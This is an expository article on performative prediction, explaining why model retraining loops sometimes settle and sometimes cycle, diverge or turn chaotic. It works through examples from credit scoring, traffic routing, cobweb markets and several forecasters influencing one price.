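# When retraining loops cycle instead of settling, and what oversight of deployed models should expect

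## How a model changes its own training data, and what settling or cycling means

A predictive model that people act on can change the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions *performative*. Developers usually try to correct the resulting errors by collecting fresh data, training a new model on it and deploying that model. But the fresh data already reflect the old model's effects, and the new model will have effects of its own. Repeating this process creates a retraining loop. Some loops settle, so that each new version is practically the same as the last. Others cycle between a few versions indefinitely, keep changing without repeating, or diverge.

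Traffic forecasts are the standard example of a prediction that defeats itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation system shows a small country road as the fastest way home, many drivers take it, and the road jams. A system retrained on that evening's travel times would send the next crowd down the main road. Recommendations, by contrast, tend to reinforce themselves. A platform predicts that visitors will like a video and displays it prominently, which produces clicks. A model trained on those clicks ranks the video at least as high as before. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) calls the two cases self-negating and self-fulfilling, and they differ in the sign of the prediction's effect on the outcome.

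### The distribution map and the stable model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded this line of work, represents the world's whole reaction to a model with a distribution map, written D(θ). The map gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. It has no memory, so deploying the same model in March and again in October produces the same distribution. This is a strong assumption, and later papers relax it, but it is useful because, if it holds, any change in the data distribution must come from a change of model.

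A model is stable ("performatively stable" in the papers) if retraining on the data it induces returns it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in the survey *Performative Prediction* that stability is easy to check by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether it does any better than the model in use. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates never contradict it.

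A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score a model assigns to it. If the coin's own bias is μ and the score adds ε times itself to that bias, the stable model's score is μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest error on the data it induces has a score of μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these scores are 0.25 and about 0.33. The second model has lower error because its more extreme score pushes the coin towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

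Economists have long asked whether a stable forecast can exist. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself, because people react to it and then react to every correction. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, answered that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, there must be a forecast that still comes true after publication. Their argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

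The theorem proves only that a self-consistent forecast exists. The philosopher Roger Buck later read it as relying on a series of corrected forecasts that gradually converges on that forecast, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called a tempting mistake. A self-consistent forecast may exist even if a forecaster who keeps correcting never reaches it. Finding it directly is also hard because, as Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster would have to know the public's entire response, including how far people believe the forecast. Retraining doesn't require this knowledge, which is much of its appeal, but it then has to converge on its own.

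### The loop with one number

Hardt gives a case simple enough to work by hand. Let f(t) be the prediction that version t makes for one item, for example how long a visitor will watch a certain video. Suppose that the average outcome, while version t is in use, equals s + b f(t). Here s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and b is the feedback coefficient: how much the next model moves when the deployed one moves by one unit. A developer who minimises squared error with plenty of data gets a new model that predicts exactly this average, so

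f(t+1) = s + b f(t).

With s = 1 and a first version that predicts 0, different values of b give very different histories.

| b | Successive versions | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 … | rises steadily to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 … | grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 … | swings ever less and settles at 0.667 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … | alternates for ever |
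| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 … | swings ever more widely |
| −1.2, clipped to the range 0 to 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 … | alternates for ever |

A stable prediction f* has to satisfy f* = s + b f*, which gives f* = s/(1 − b). (At b = 1 there is no such number, and the prediction simply climbs by s every round.) Subtract this equation from the recursion and s drops out:

f(t+1) − f* = b (f(t) − f*), and therefore f(t) − f* = bᵗ (f(0) − f*).

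Each retraining multiplies the remaining error by b, so after t rounds the size of the error is |b|ᵗ times what it was at the start. The error dies out if |b| is below 1 and grows if |b| is above 1, whether b is positive or negative. A negative b also flips the sign of the error every round, which puts successive versions alternately above and below the stable point. For example, the error halves every round with either b = 0.5 or b = −0.5, but the versions stay on one side of the stable point with b = 0.5 and alternate sides with b = −0.5.

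Strong positive feedback can be harmless in the long run, but it slows convergence. In Hardt's example, a click is determined 90% by the model's own ranking and 10% by the item's quality. With b = 0.9 and s equal to a tenth of the quality, the stable prediction equals the quality exactly. However, removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 retrainings, and few developers can expect everything else to stay constant for that long.

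The two loops in the table that alternate between 0 and 1 do so for different reasons. At b = −1, the size of the swing depends on where the loop began. A first version of 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, and even a slight weakening of the feedback, for example to b = −0.99, makes the swing fade. In the clipped loop, the limits on the prediction create the cycle. A first version of 0.5 is close to the stable point of 0.4545, but the error grows by a fifth each round. At the thirteenth retraining the prediction hits the lower limit, and from then on it alternates between 0 and 1. Every starting value except the stable point leads to this cycle, and modest changes in b don't alter it. Probabilities, prices and budgets nearly all have limits, so a permanent cycle is a more realistic outcome of strong negative feedback than swings that grow forever. Averaging the versions in the clipped loop doesn't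 recover the stable point either, because the average is 0.5.

An observer can tell early which history is under way. Hardt shows that, as long as the model has moved at all, one can calculate b from three successive versions by dividing the latest change by the change before it. If the versions are 0, 1 and 0.5, b is −0.5 divided by 1, or −0.5, and one can then calculate the stable point.

### What makes the swings grow or die out

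Agricultural economists have studied the same equation for almost a century under the name of the cobweb model. Farmers plant according to last season's price, so a high price leads to a glut, which leads to a low price. In the notation of *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting* (Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad), the price follows the recursion above, with b equal to minus the slope of supply divided by the slope of demand. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023) traces the theory to three economists who published it in 1930. One of them, Umberto Ricci, used Henry Moore's estimates for American potatoes. In the form George Stigler later gave them, the slopes were 0.801 for supply and 0.702 for demand, so b is about −1.14 and the swings grow. Ricci declared the potato trade "at the mercy of the tragic fate of a growing disequilibrium", but also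 showed that a slight change in the supply curve would make the swings persist at a constant size or fade. Similarly, an estimate of b close to −1 from real data is not enough to tell whether a loop's swings will grow or fade.

Averaging over a longer history is a simple way to make negative feedback more stable. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad find that if producers forecast next season's price from an equal-weighted average of the last n prices (in logarithms), the market stays stable until supply responds n times as strongly as demand. The classical cobweb fails at a ratio of 1. In retraining, the equivalent is to train on data pooled from several deployments. With b = −1.2 and equal parts of data from the last two versions, the sequence runs 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51 and approaches 0.4545. Pooling works because errors on opposite sides cancel, so it cannot stabilize the sequence when b is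 above 1 and all the errors lie on one side.

Hardt's remedy is to penalize large predictions. A penalty of strength δ divides the right-hand side of the recursion by 1 + δ, so the loop converges whenever |b| is smaller than 1 + δ. The penalty also changes the value at which retraining settles. For b = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, that value is 0.37 instead of 0.4545, although a developer who knows b can calculate one from the other.

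Delay makes matters worse, at least in traffic models. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) simulates drivers who choose between two identical roads using somewhat outdated travel times. Below a critical delay, an imbalance between the roads fades away. Above it, traffic swings from one road to the other with growing force until both are jammed. Giving drivers averaged travel times can prevent this, and so can withholding the information from some of them. But when the information is nearly current, averaging does harm because an average over the past adds delay. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020), simulated drivers who re-route at every junction can keep switching between two parallel highways indefinitely, and slowing their reaction to congestion stops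 the switching. An earlier simulation study, *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, encountered the switching as a practical problem. Its route planner used the previous round's travel times and sent trips back and forth between equivalent roads, even though the programmers had distorted each driver's view of those times by up to 30%. These models of drivers make the mechanism credible but give little evidence of how large b is on any actual road.

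### Cycles, recurrence, chaos and runaway growth

A *cycle* is a sequence of model versions that repeats after a fixed number of retrainings, called its *period*. The alternation between 0 and 1 has period two. A version's *phase* is its position in the cycle, which matters to anyone who tests the system at intervals. An auditor who examined every second version of that loop would always see the same phase, record 0, 0, 0, 0 and wrongly conclude that the loop had settled.

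A single number with linear feedback can only produce cycles of period two. Longer cycles can appear when the prediction for one item affects the data on another. Hardt's general version of the recursion replaces b with a matrix B, so the error after t rounds is B applied t times to the initial error. If there are two items and B rotates the pair of errors by a quarter turn, the versions circle the stable point with period four. If B rotates the errors by one radian instead, no whole number of steps completes a whole number of turns, so the versions never repeat exactly. They still show *recurrence*, which means returning arbitrarily close to earlier states infinitely often, with or without exact repetition.

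*Chaos* requires a nonlinear response. It means bounded behaviour that follows a fixed rule with no randomness, never settles, and repeatedly drives nearby starting points apart. The textbook case is f(t+1) = 4 f(t) (1 − f(t)). Two loops that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are at 0.45 and 0.72 after eight rounds. Cobweb markets can also be chaotic. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad cite work by Carl Chiarella in which an S-shaped supply curve makes the price stable, cyclical or chaotic, depending on the parameters. In a chaotic loop, someone who knows the rule exactly and the present version to three decimals still cannot forecast the version ten retrainings ahead.

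The remaining possibility is *runaway growth*, in which the versions eventually go past any fixed limit. They can move in one direction, as at b = 1.5, or in widening swings, as at b = −1.2 without the clipping.

### A cut-off that leaves no stable model

In all the one-number examples except b = 1, a stable model existed, even where retraining could not reach it. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model. The model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least one half, and always 1 otherwise. This would happen if a doctor treated every patient whose predicted risk was at least 50%, the treatment always worked, and every untreated patient fell ill.

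If the deployed model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so the next version predicts 0. Then nobody gets the treatment, every outcome is 1, and the version after that predicts 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever. It would change any other prediction too, because every θ of one half or more produces zeros and every lower θ produces ones. In the pencil drawing, the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

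Each version in this cycle fits its training data perfectly, but once deployed it has a loss of 1 on every case, the maximum possible. A constant prediction of one half would have a loss of only 1/4. Small experiments would not reveal the problem, because changing the prediction from 1 to 0.95 does not change the outcomes. A developer who measured b this way on the deployed model would get zero and expect the loop to settle at once.

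The example is exaggerated, but physicians and schools often do act on a threshold. When they do, the distribution map jumps, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, so the standard convergence theorem for weak and smooth feedback does not apply. The alternation can occur even when the treatment is imperfect. If 30% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients fall ill, a model that gives one risk to the whole group alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. If only 40% of the untreated fall ill, a prediction of 0.4 triggers no treatment and comes true. The loop alternates only when the two rates lie on opposite sides of the cut-off. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who randomises over models can always predict accurately, even in these cases, but adds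 that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

### Outside drift and collapse

Data also change for reasons unconnected with the model, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift. It can be hard to distinguish this drift from a cycle produced by the loop using only a record of model versions. Suppose b = 0.5, so that the loop would settle on its own, but the outside part s alternates between 1 and 2, as demand might between summer and winter. The versions then end up alternating between 2.67 and 3.33. Hardt proves that a convergent loop in a periodic environment is drawn into a periodic path, and warns that successive changes no longer isolate b once the environment moves. In this example, dividing one change by the one before gives −1, as a self-defeating loop would, even though the true feedback is positive and mild.

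If the distribution map is memoryless, keeping one version deployed for two rounds can show whether the loop or the season is causing the swings. The data will stop changing as soon as the model does if the loop is the cause, but will keep swinging if the season is. The test requires skipping an update, and it needs more than two rounds where people respond slowly, since they may still be adjusting to the previous version.

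In model collapse, the loss of variety when developers train generative models on generated text, the loop settles on a bad model instead of cycling. A word missing from one round's sample is missing from the next model, and over many rounds the output can become uniform. In Hardt's treatment of language models, a share λ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human data. The distance from the human distribution then shrinks by the factor λ every round, so λ acts as a positive b and nothing alternates. With λ = 1 and unlimited data the model doesn't change, so the loss of rare words comes from the finite samples rather than the feedback itself. Successive versions of a collapsing model become more alike as their output narrows, whereas versions in a cycle continue to differ and the output of each may be as varied as ever.

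## A lender that retrains while applicants adapt

Credit scoring is the usual test case for retraining loops, because loan applicants have an obvious reason to change the data that a lender's model uses. Perdomo and colleagues simulated such a lender with 18,357 real credit records from a public data set and invented the applicants' responses. About 45% of the records came from people who had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants can change three of them: how much of their credit lines they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold.

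The lender fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The model gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of default. Applicants know the weights and want a low score, but the effort required to change a feature grows with the square of the change. They therefore do best by shifting each changeable feature by ε times its weight, in whichever direction lowers the score. A large ε means manipulation is easy. Only the records change, so a person who would have defaulted still defaults. In each round, the lender refits the model to the altered records and deploys the result.

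The loop converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when it was large. Perdomo and colleagues repeated the simulation with only two features, both of which applicants could change, to make the path of the weights visible. With a small ε, the weights settled close to those with the lowest error after deployment, but with a large ε they oscillated. Sampling noise did not affect these results, because the researchers treated the records as the whole population.

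### Why the weights swing

A one-feature version with squared error instead of the logistic loss shows the mechanism. Suppose that the feature and the outcome both have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the lender predicts the outcome as w times the feature, with no constant term. Every applicant lowers the feature by εw. The average product of feature and outcome stays at 0.5, but the average squared feature rises from 1 to 1 + ε²w². Least squares divides the one by the other, so the next weight is

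w(t+1) = 0.5 / (1 + ε² w(t)²).

A large weight makes applicants move a long way, which makes the next weight small. Applicants then barely move, and the weight after that is large again. With ε = 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.431, 0.422, and they settle at 0.424. With ε = 5, they are 0.5, 0.069, 0.447, 0.083, 0.426, and they approach a cycle that alternates between 0.4 and 0.1. The weights switch from settling to cycling at ε = 4.

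The cycle complicates evaluating a version before its release. The table gives the mean squared error for ε = 5. Predicting 0 for everyone would give an error of 1.

| Weight | Error on its training data | Error once deployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.223 (stable) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The version that looks best before deployment does worst afterwards, even worse than making no prediction. An auditor who tested only deployed versions with weight 0.1 would find nothing alarming.

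The missing constant term matters because everyone moves by the same amount. A lender with a freely adjustable constant could add that shift back, and this loop would settle after one retraining. The loss function that Perdomo and colleagues print also has no free constant. But a constant can cancel only the part of the shift that all applicants share. If the strength of their responses varies with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the feature and the outcome, the lender gets exactly the recursion above with ε = 5, with or without a constant.

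### When retraining must settle

The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues prove depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the deployed parameters move by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the credit simulation it is the same ε as before. The smoothness constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The curvature γ is the least rate at which the slope rises as the parameters move away from their best fit. The feedback ratio is

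ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each exact retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less.

The proof compares two deployed models, A and B, a distance Δ apart. The data they induce differ by at most εΔ. At the best fit to A's data, the slope of the loss is zero on A's data and therefore at most βεΔ on B's. The slope on B's data rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the best fit to B's data, so the two best fits are at most βεΔ/γ, or ρΔ, apart. This bound grows with the shift in the data and shrinks with the curvature of the loss. Retraining replaces each model with the best fit to its data, so when ρ is below 1, every round brings the two sequences of models closer. If A is the stable model, retraining leaves it unchanged and B's successors converge to it.

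Convergence can still be slow when ρ is close to 1, as it was with b = 0.9 in the click example. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ρ below one half and guarantee only that the versions get close to the stable model and stay close to it. Small irregular changes are therefore normal even in a loop that has settled.

In the simulation, γ was 1,000 divided by the number of records, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2. The theorem therefore guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 met this condition, but the loop also converged at larger ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) reran the simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* with some applicants reacting late, and the loop still converged at ε = 1 and ε = 25. With the original penalty, ρ would be at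 least 37 at ε = 1. The theorem's condition was much stricter than these simulations needed because β and γ describe the worst data point and the worst direction of movement, and most retraining steps involve neither.

The theorem cannot be sharpened in general under the same assumptions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which the error shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees. A loop with ρ below 1 will therefore settle, but a loop with ρ above 1 may or may not. ρ also has no sign. In the one-number loop with squared error, it equals the size of b, so b = 1.2 and b = −1.2 both give ρ = 1.2, although the first loop runs away in one direction and the second swings back and forth.

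### Weak feedback that still alternates

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can cycle even when feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a loss of βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ when θ is deployed. A developer who retrains takes y as given, so the loss is a straight line in θ. The line slopes upwards if the deployed θ was positive, making −1 the best fit, and downwards if it was negative, making 1 the best fit. Unless the starting θ is exactly 0, successive versions end up alternating between 1 and −1, whether ε is 1 or one millionth.

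Every version of the model in this cycle has a loss of βε once deployed, compared with 0 for the stable model. When ε is small, a monitor that tracks only the average loss could therefore miss that the model reverses itself at every retraining.

Retraining can also cycle when the loss has a sharp kink, even if the loss has curvature. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, successive versions of the model alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε), where ε is the strength of the feedback, so weaker feedback produces wider swings. With ε = 0.01, they go from 2 to −50 and back.

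Neural networks generally fail the curvature condition because their losses are not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the condition by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. Common losses do curve in the prediction, so retraining can converge without any curvature in the parameters. However, the proof needs a stricter measure of how much the data change, the χ² divergence, which is infinite when one model induces records that never occur under another. The proof therefore doesn't cover a finite set of applicants who all shift by exactly ε times the weights. In the paper's simulation, people who are likely to be rejected instead redraw their changeable features at random. The paper also gives an example of a loop that satisfies all its conditions when the earth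 mover's distance replaces the χ² divergence, but still alternates between two models.

### Penalties and partial updates

A lender has little control over how applicants respond, but it can add curvature to the loss. In the one-number loop, Hardt's penalty does this and divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With s = 1, b = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the factor that multiplies the error in each round changes from −1.2 to −0.8. Successive predictions are 0, 0.667, 0.133, 0.560 and 0.219, and they settle at 0.370 instead of the true stable value, 0.455. The penalty makes the loop converge but leaves a lasting bias. When the lender predicts 0.370, the average outcome is 0.556, which is 1 + δ times the prediction.

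Hardt's method of calculating b from three successive versions still works if the lender multiplies the ratio of the two changes, here −0.8, by 1.5. Two retrainings are therefore enough to find the true stable value. The lender can deploy this value at once, but it cannot go back to its old routine, because another penalised retraining would move the prediction to 0.303, and without the penalty any small error would again grow by a fifth each round.

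In the straight-line example, Perdomo and colleagues penalise the distance from the starting model instead. With ε = 0.01 and the penalty they propose, each round multiplies the error by about −0.1, so the alternation dies out quickly. But a loop that starts at 1 settles at 0.91, far from the original stable model at 0. The loss at 0.91 is low only because the feedback is weak.

Partial updating avoids this bias. If the lender moves only a fraction η of the way from the deployed prediction to the retrained one, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − b). With b = −1.2 and η = 0.5, this factor is −0.1 and the versions are 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, so the loop is very close to the true stable value after three updates. A small enough η stabilises negative feedback of any strength. Partial updating only slows convergence when b is between 0 and 1, and it cannot stabilise the loop when b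 is above 1, because the factor then exceeds 1 for every η.

A common form of partial updating is to take one gradient step per deployment instead of refitting the model completely. In the credit simulation, this was slower than full retraining but also converged for small ε, although none of the ε values tried met the theorem's stricter condition for gradient steps. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes a case in which only gradient steps converge. A shop sets a price, and demand falls as the price rises. Full retraining treats demand as fixed, so the loss is linear in price and retraining never converges. Gradient steps converge to the stable price, but average demand at that price is zero, so the shop earns nothing. In a second experiment on the credit data, gradient steps brought a small neural network to a stable model.

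How much to learn between deployments is a separate choice. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced and compared two schedules, one that deploys after every data point and one that processes many data points before each deployment. In its comparison, the first generally did better when feedback was weak and the second when it was stronger. Deployments also cost money and take staff time. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

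Pooling data from two rounds lets a loop settle under negative feedback twice as strong, but the improvement is smaller when the direction of the feedback is unknown. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that training on equal parts of the last two rounds' data leaves the set of stable models unchanged and raises the limit on their version of the feedback ratio from 1 to about 1.155. They have not yet proved a better guarantee by averaging over more rounds.

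Hardt's main result for strong positive feedback is that a large enough penalty always works. If every item has the same b, the penalised loop settles on predictions proportional to the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, so the ranking is right even though the predictions are too small. When only the ranking matters, a developer can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that this recovers the right ranking from almost any start, however strong the positive feedback. Rescaling doesn't fix strong negative feedback, though. With b = −2 and a model-independent part of strength 1, a rescaled loop that starts with the right ranking keeps alternating between that ranking and its reverse.

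These results hold only if the average outcome for given features follows the recursion, as it might when a high score raises the interest rate and so the risk of default. It may not follow the recursion when applicants disguise their features. The ranking can also be wrong if b varies between items. With δ = 0.5, an item with s = 0.8 and b = 0.5 settles at 0.8, above the 0.667 reached by an item with s = 1 and b = 0.

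### Applicants who react late or not at all

Real applicants take time to learn about a new scoring rule, and their present finances depend on their past ones. Brown and colleagues therefore let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model, which makes the condition for convergence stricter. In their example, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ the deployed prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each round multiplies the gap between successive versions by 2ε. The loop fails to settle once ε reaches one half, whereas without the εd term the limit would be 1. A population that depends on its own past can even alternate between two states under one fixed model, so if the data keep moving after a lender freezes its model, the cause may still lie within the loop.

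Delay can make the swings die out when it varies between applicants. If b is −1.2 and half of the applicants respond to the current version while the other half respond to the previous one, the data are the same mixture that pooling two rounds would produce, and the swings shrink. If everyone responds one round late, the swings still grow, but a full swing takes four retrainings instead of two.

In their credit simulation, Brown and colleagues used three copies of the same records to represent three groups of applicants, who responded respectively to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining every round always reached the stable model in less time than retraining every third round, but at ε = 1 and ε = 25 the slower schedule needed fewer retrainings. At both values, accuracy was high long before the weights stopped changing. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25,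 the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the model was retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it was retrained every third round. Monitoring accuracy alone can therefore miss that retraining is still changing who benefits.

Some of the data may not respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) represents each round's data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside the loop. This share weakens the feedback, so the guarantee only needs (1 − α)ρ to be below 1. With b = −1.2, if a quarter of applicants don't respond to the model, the factor becomes −0.9, whose magnitude is below 1.

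However, the stable model now changes whenever the outside data change. Lee and Zrnic tested this with records of 30,000 credit-card customers, again with modelled responses. They added up how much worse each retrained model did than that round's stable model. A larger share of outside data reduced this total when the outside data stayed the same, but increased it when they jumped at random every round, because each retraining moved towards a stable model that had already changed.

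### How real applicants respond

All these credit simulations use real records, but they model the applicants' response with an assumed formula that moves every applicant by ε times the weights. The simulations show that a lender facing such applicants can end up in a cycle, but they don't estimate ε for an actual lender.

The closest empirical evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya, where by one estimate 27% of adults had a loan from a phone-based credit app at the time. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes how researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated these lenders. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them cash based on that use. Participants earned a reward if the app classified them as high earners. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), people who could see the rule's weights tended to change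 their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied widely, while people who could not see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

This variation could make a loop more or less stable. People who guess wrongly weaken the average response, but in the one-feature example, differences between applicants alone were enough to cause a cycle. The experiment measured responses to scoring rules and did not follow a lender through a long series of retrainings, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

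The simulated applicants also differ from real ones in that they gain from any reduction in their score, whereas a real applicant may gain only by crossing the approval cut-off. As with the doctor's 50% threshold, the data can then jump in response to a small change in the model, so no finite ρ exists. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* also finds that, in the standard model of such applicants, whether a stable solution exists depends on every applicant responding perfectly.

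A lender would have trouble measuring how applicants respond to its model. ICLR Blogposts notes that developers rarely see how a deployment shifts the data, and argues that giving different models to different groups of people to find out would be highly unethical. Brown and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify whether a fixed response rule exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

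## Several forecasters who move the same market

Several firms in a market often predict the same outcome, and all of them affect it, so each retrains on data that the others have influenced. Suppose that 12 forecasters predict a price, and that the price falls by 0.1 whenever any one of them raises its prediction by 1. A forecaster that retrains while the other 11 keep their models has a feedback coefficient of b = −0.1 and settles almost at once. But if all 12 retrain together on the same data, they arrive at the same prediction f. The average outcome is then s − 1.2f, so b is −1.2 and the swings grow by a fifth every round. A forecaster that experimented only with its own model would measure −0.1 and would not detect this instability.

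### Influence and learning rate

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse a richer version of this example. Each of n forecasters uses a linear model to predict the outcome as a weighted sum of features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Forecaster i has an influence λᵢ, which means that the outcome falls by λᵢ for each unit increase in that forecaster's prediction. In the paper's example, the forecasters are hedge funds that predict a price, and a fund's influence is its capital. The total influence is L = λ₁ + … + λₙ.

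Between deployments, each forecaster adjusts its model's weights to reduce squared error instead of refitting the model completely. The adjustment follows exponentiated gradient, a multiplicative update rule. The forecaster first uses data that all the current models have jointly produced to estimate gₖ, the rate at which its loss would rise if it increased weight k. It then multiplies each weight k by exp(−η gₖ), where η is a learning rate that a cautious forecaster keeps small, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

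Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given influences, all the models converge to the stable one if the learning rates are small enough. The forecasters may use different rates, as long as the ratio between the largest and the smallest stays bounded, and they may start from any positive weights. A weight of zero would stay at zero because the rule only multiplies. The proof also needs some technical conditions, for example that no feature duplicates the others. The proof uses a single function of all the models, Φ, which is lowest at the stable model. Each forecaster's gradient, multiplied by its influence, is the slope of Φ along that forecaster's own weights, so very small steps by everyone lower Φ. The stable model is also the most accurate one, unlike in the biased-coin example.

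The second theorem fixes the learning rate, however small, and lets the total influence L grow. With two features and a common learning rate, the system is chaotic once L exceeds a certain level. This holds whether L is large because a few forecasters are powerful or because many weak ones have joined.

### Where the stable model stops attracting

Piliouras and Yu illustrate both theorems with a simulation in which the two features have variances of 3 and 7. All forecasters start from the same model, see the same data and make the same changes, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. It follows

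p(t+1) = p(t) / [p(t) + (1 − p(t)) exp(u(p(t) − 0.7))], with u = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight is 0.7. If p is above 0.7, the exponential is greater than 1 and p falls. If p is below 0.7, p rises. The steepness u sets the strength of this correction.

Piliouras and Yu do not calculate the steepness at which the correction becomes too strong, but it follows from their formula. In terms of the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the formula is simply

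z(t+1) = z(t) − u(p(t) − 0.7).

Near 0.7, a small change in p changes z by 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 1/0.21 times as much. If p is δ above the stable weight, the next z is δ/0.21 − uδ above its stable value. Converting back to p multiplies this by 0.21, so the next deviation is (1 − 0.21u)δ. The slope 1 − 0.21u plays the same role as b in the one-number loop. When u exceeds 2/0.21, or about 9.5, the slope falls below −1 and the stable model stops attracting nearby versions. With η = 0.05, u equals 1 + L, so this happens when the total influence L exceeds about 8.5. The run that Piliouras and Yu describe as chaotic has L = 14 and a slope of −2.15.

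*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) gives the same condition for any stable weight v, which repels nearby versions when the steepness exceeds 2/(v(1 − v)). The formula also describes drivers choosing between two roads, where p is the share on one of them.

Iterating the formula with η = 0.05 gives the long-run behaviour below. Only the row for L = 14 corresponds to the paper's chaotic run.

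| Total influence L | Slope at 0.7 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −0.05 | settles at 0.7 |
| 8 | −0.89 | settles at 0.7 in shrinking swings |
| 9 | −1.10 | alternates between 0.83 and 0.57 |
| 12 | −1.73 | repeats 0.41, 0.97, 0.48, 0.94 |
| 14 | −2.15 | irregular: 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59 … |
| 19 | −3.20 | repeats 0.97, 0.13, 0.9999 |

If each forecaster has an influence of 0.5, 17 of them can settle but 18 cannot, even though the first 17 have changed nothing. A group can therefore be unstable even when each forecaster is cautious. Gradual updates help greatly, since complete refitting in this example would be stable only for L below 1. But the limit depends on η(1 + L), so every forecaster has to lower its learning rate as others join. At L = 14, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.032, and a forecaster can't calculate this limit from its own influence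 alone.

The simulation illustrates the mathematics and isn't a model of any real market. The forecasters' influence produces the entire outcome apart from noise, and at L = 14 the outcome falls by 14 when they all raise their predictions by 1. Piliouras and Yu don't estimate L for an actual market, but they show that the irregular pattern persists when the forecasters estimate their gradients from samples.

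### What the loss and the average reveal

In the chaotic run, the loss also varies chaotically. For these features the expected loss is 1 + (1 + L)²(2.1 + 10(p − 0.7)²). At L = 14 this is 473.5 for the stable model but about 765 when p is 0.34, so the problem could be detected by monitoring the loss alone. The alternation at L = 9 could not be detected this way, as in the straight-line example, because the two weights are equally far from 0.7 and the loss is therefore about 227 in both phases, compared with 211 for the stable model.

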